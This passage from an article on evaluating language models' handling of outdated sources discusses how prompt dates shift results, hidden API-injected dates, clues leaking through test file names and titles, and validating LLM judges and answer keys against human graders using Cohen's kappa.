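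Overall accuracy typically changed by only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Matched items, however, depend on individual answers, so a model might seem to respond to Dana's reversal when it is responding to a different date in the prompt. Dates can affect the grading too. When GPT-5.4 compared two differing answers that a model had given under different dates, it preferred one of them 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

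Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Dating the Model*. They ran nine models with every date in 2024 and found differences of up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. These figures compare the best and worst days of the year, so two ordinary runs would usually differ by much less. No date was consistently better, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a good one.

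Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt where possible, and otherwise keeping it constant and reporting it. A test of outdated sources needs a date, so the developer has to keep it constant. Zahran and colleagues found that none of 11 widely used testing programs did this by default. Once the date and the other settings were held constant, they could reproduce their own results exactly.

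Developers can't always control which date a model is given. Willison (2025) showed in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that OpenAI's API gave GPT-5 the current date even when a developer supplied a different system prompt. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a test built on search results from a particular day. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. Three did so, but GPT-5 mini gave the date as 12 February because it gave priority to the hidden date.

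When developers can't set the date, they can calculate every date in the test from the day of the run, so that Dana's post is always 69 months old. They should run all the models on the same day and save the full prompts, since the dates in them will be different in the next run.

### Clues in the test data

A test should also leave out labels such as "old" and "outdated". Real sources rarely carry them, and in Yadav's experiments they made some memory systems look better than they were. Removing every clue is difficult. Shah and colleagues deleted sentences that mentioned a replacement from the abstracts but left the titles alone, and two of the 48 newer RFCs had titles that named the older one, such as "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Even so, Gemini missed the fault in both cases when the record listed the older documents as in force.

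In the Dana test, a file called "old_post.txt" or a thread called "I changed my mind" would reveal the answer. A simple check is to show a model only the file names, titles and dates and ask which items contain a reversal. If the model does better than chance, those details still contain clues.

### Checking judges against people

A developer who uses an LLM judge to grade thousands of answers should first compare it with human graders on a sample. The judge in *STALE* agreed with people 95.8% of the time, and the one Cattan and colleagues used agreed 89%. A single agreement figure can be misleading when the error is rare. If people find 5 answers in 100 that present an old view as current, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time but finds none of the errors.

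Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that approves everything would agree with these people 95% of the time by chance, so its kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ 0.05 = 0. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* reports kappa along with separate rates for correct detections and false alarms. Those rates also show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

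The answer key needs checking as well. Shah and colleagues first developed their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, using an answer key an AI system had helped build. When people reviewed 60 of the cases, they reached a different outcome from the key in 18. A person also agreed with the automatic scoring on only 70% of replies, below the 95% the team had required in advance, so the team didn't base any of its main findings on this material.

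To check its grading notes, OpenAI wrote sample responses to each prompt, had people label them as compliant or not, and investigated whenever the automatic verdict differed. A developer could check the judge for the Dana test in the same way, by writing one right answer and four wrong ones for each item, with each wrong answer losing a different mark. If the judge approves "Dana would never use it in production" when the only evidence is from 2021, the developer will find out that the judge can't grade tense before relying on its scores.
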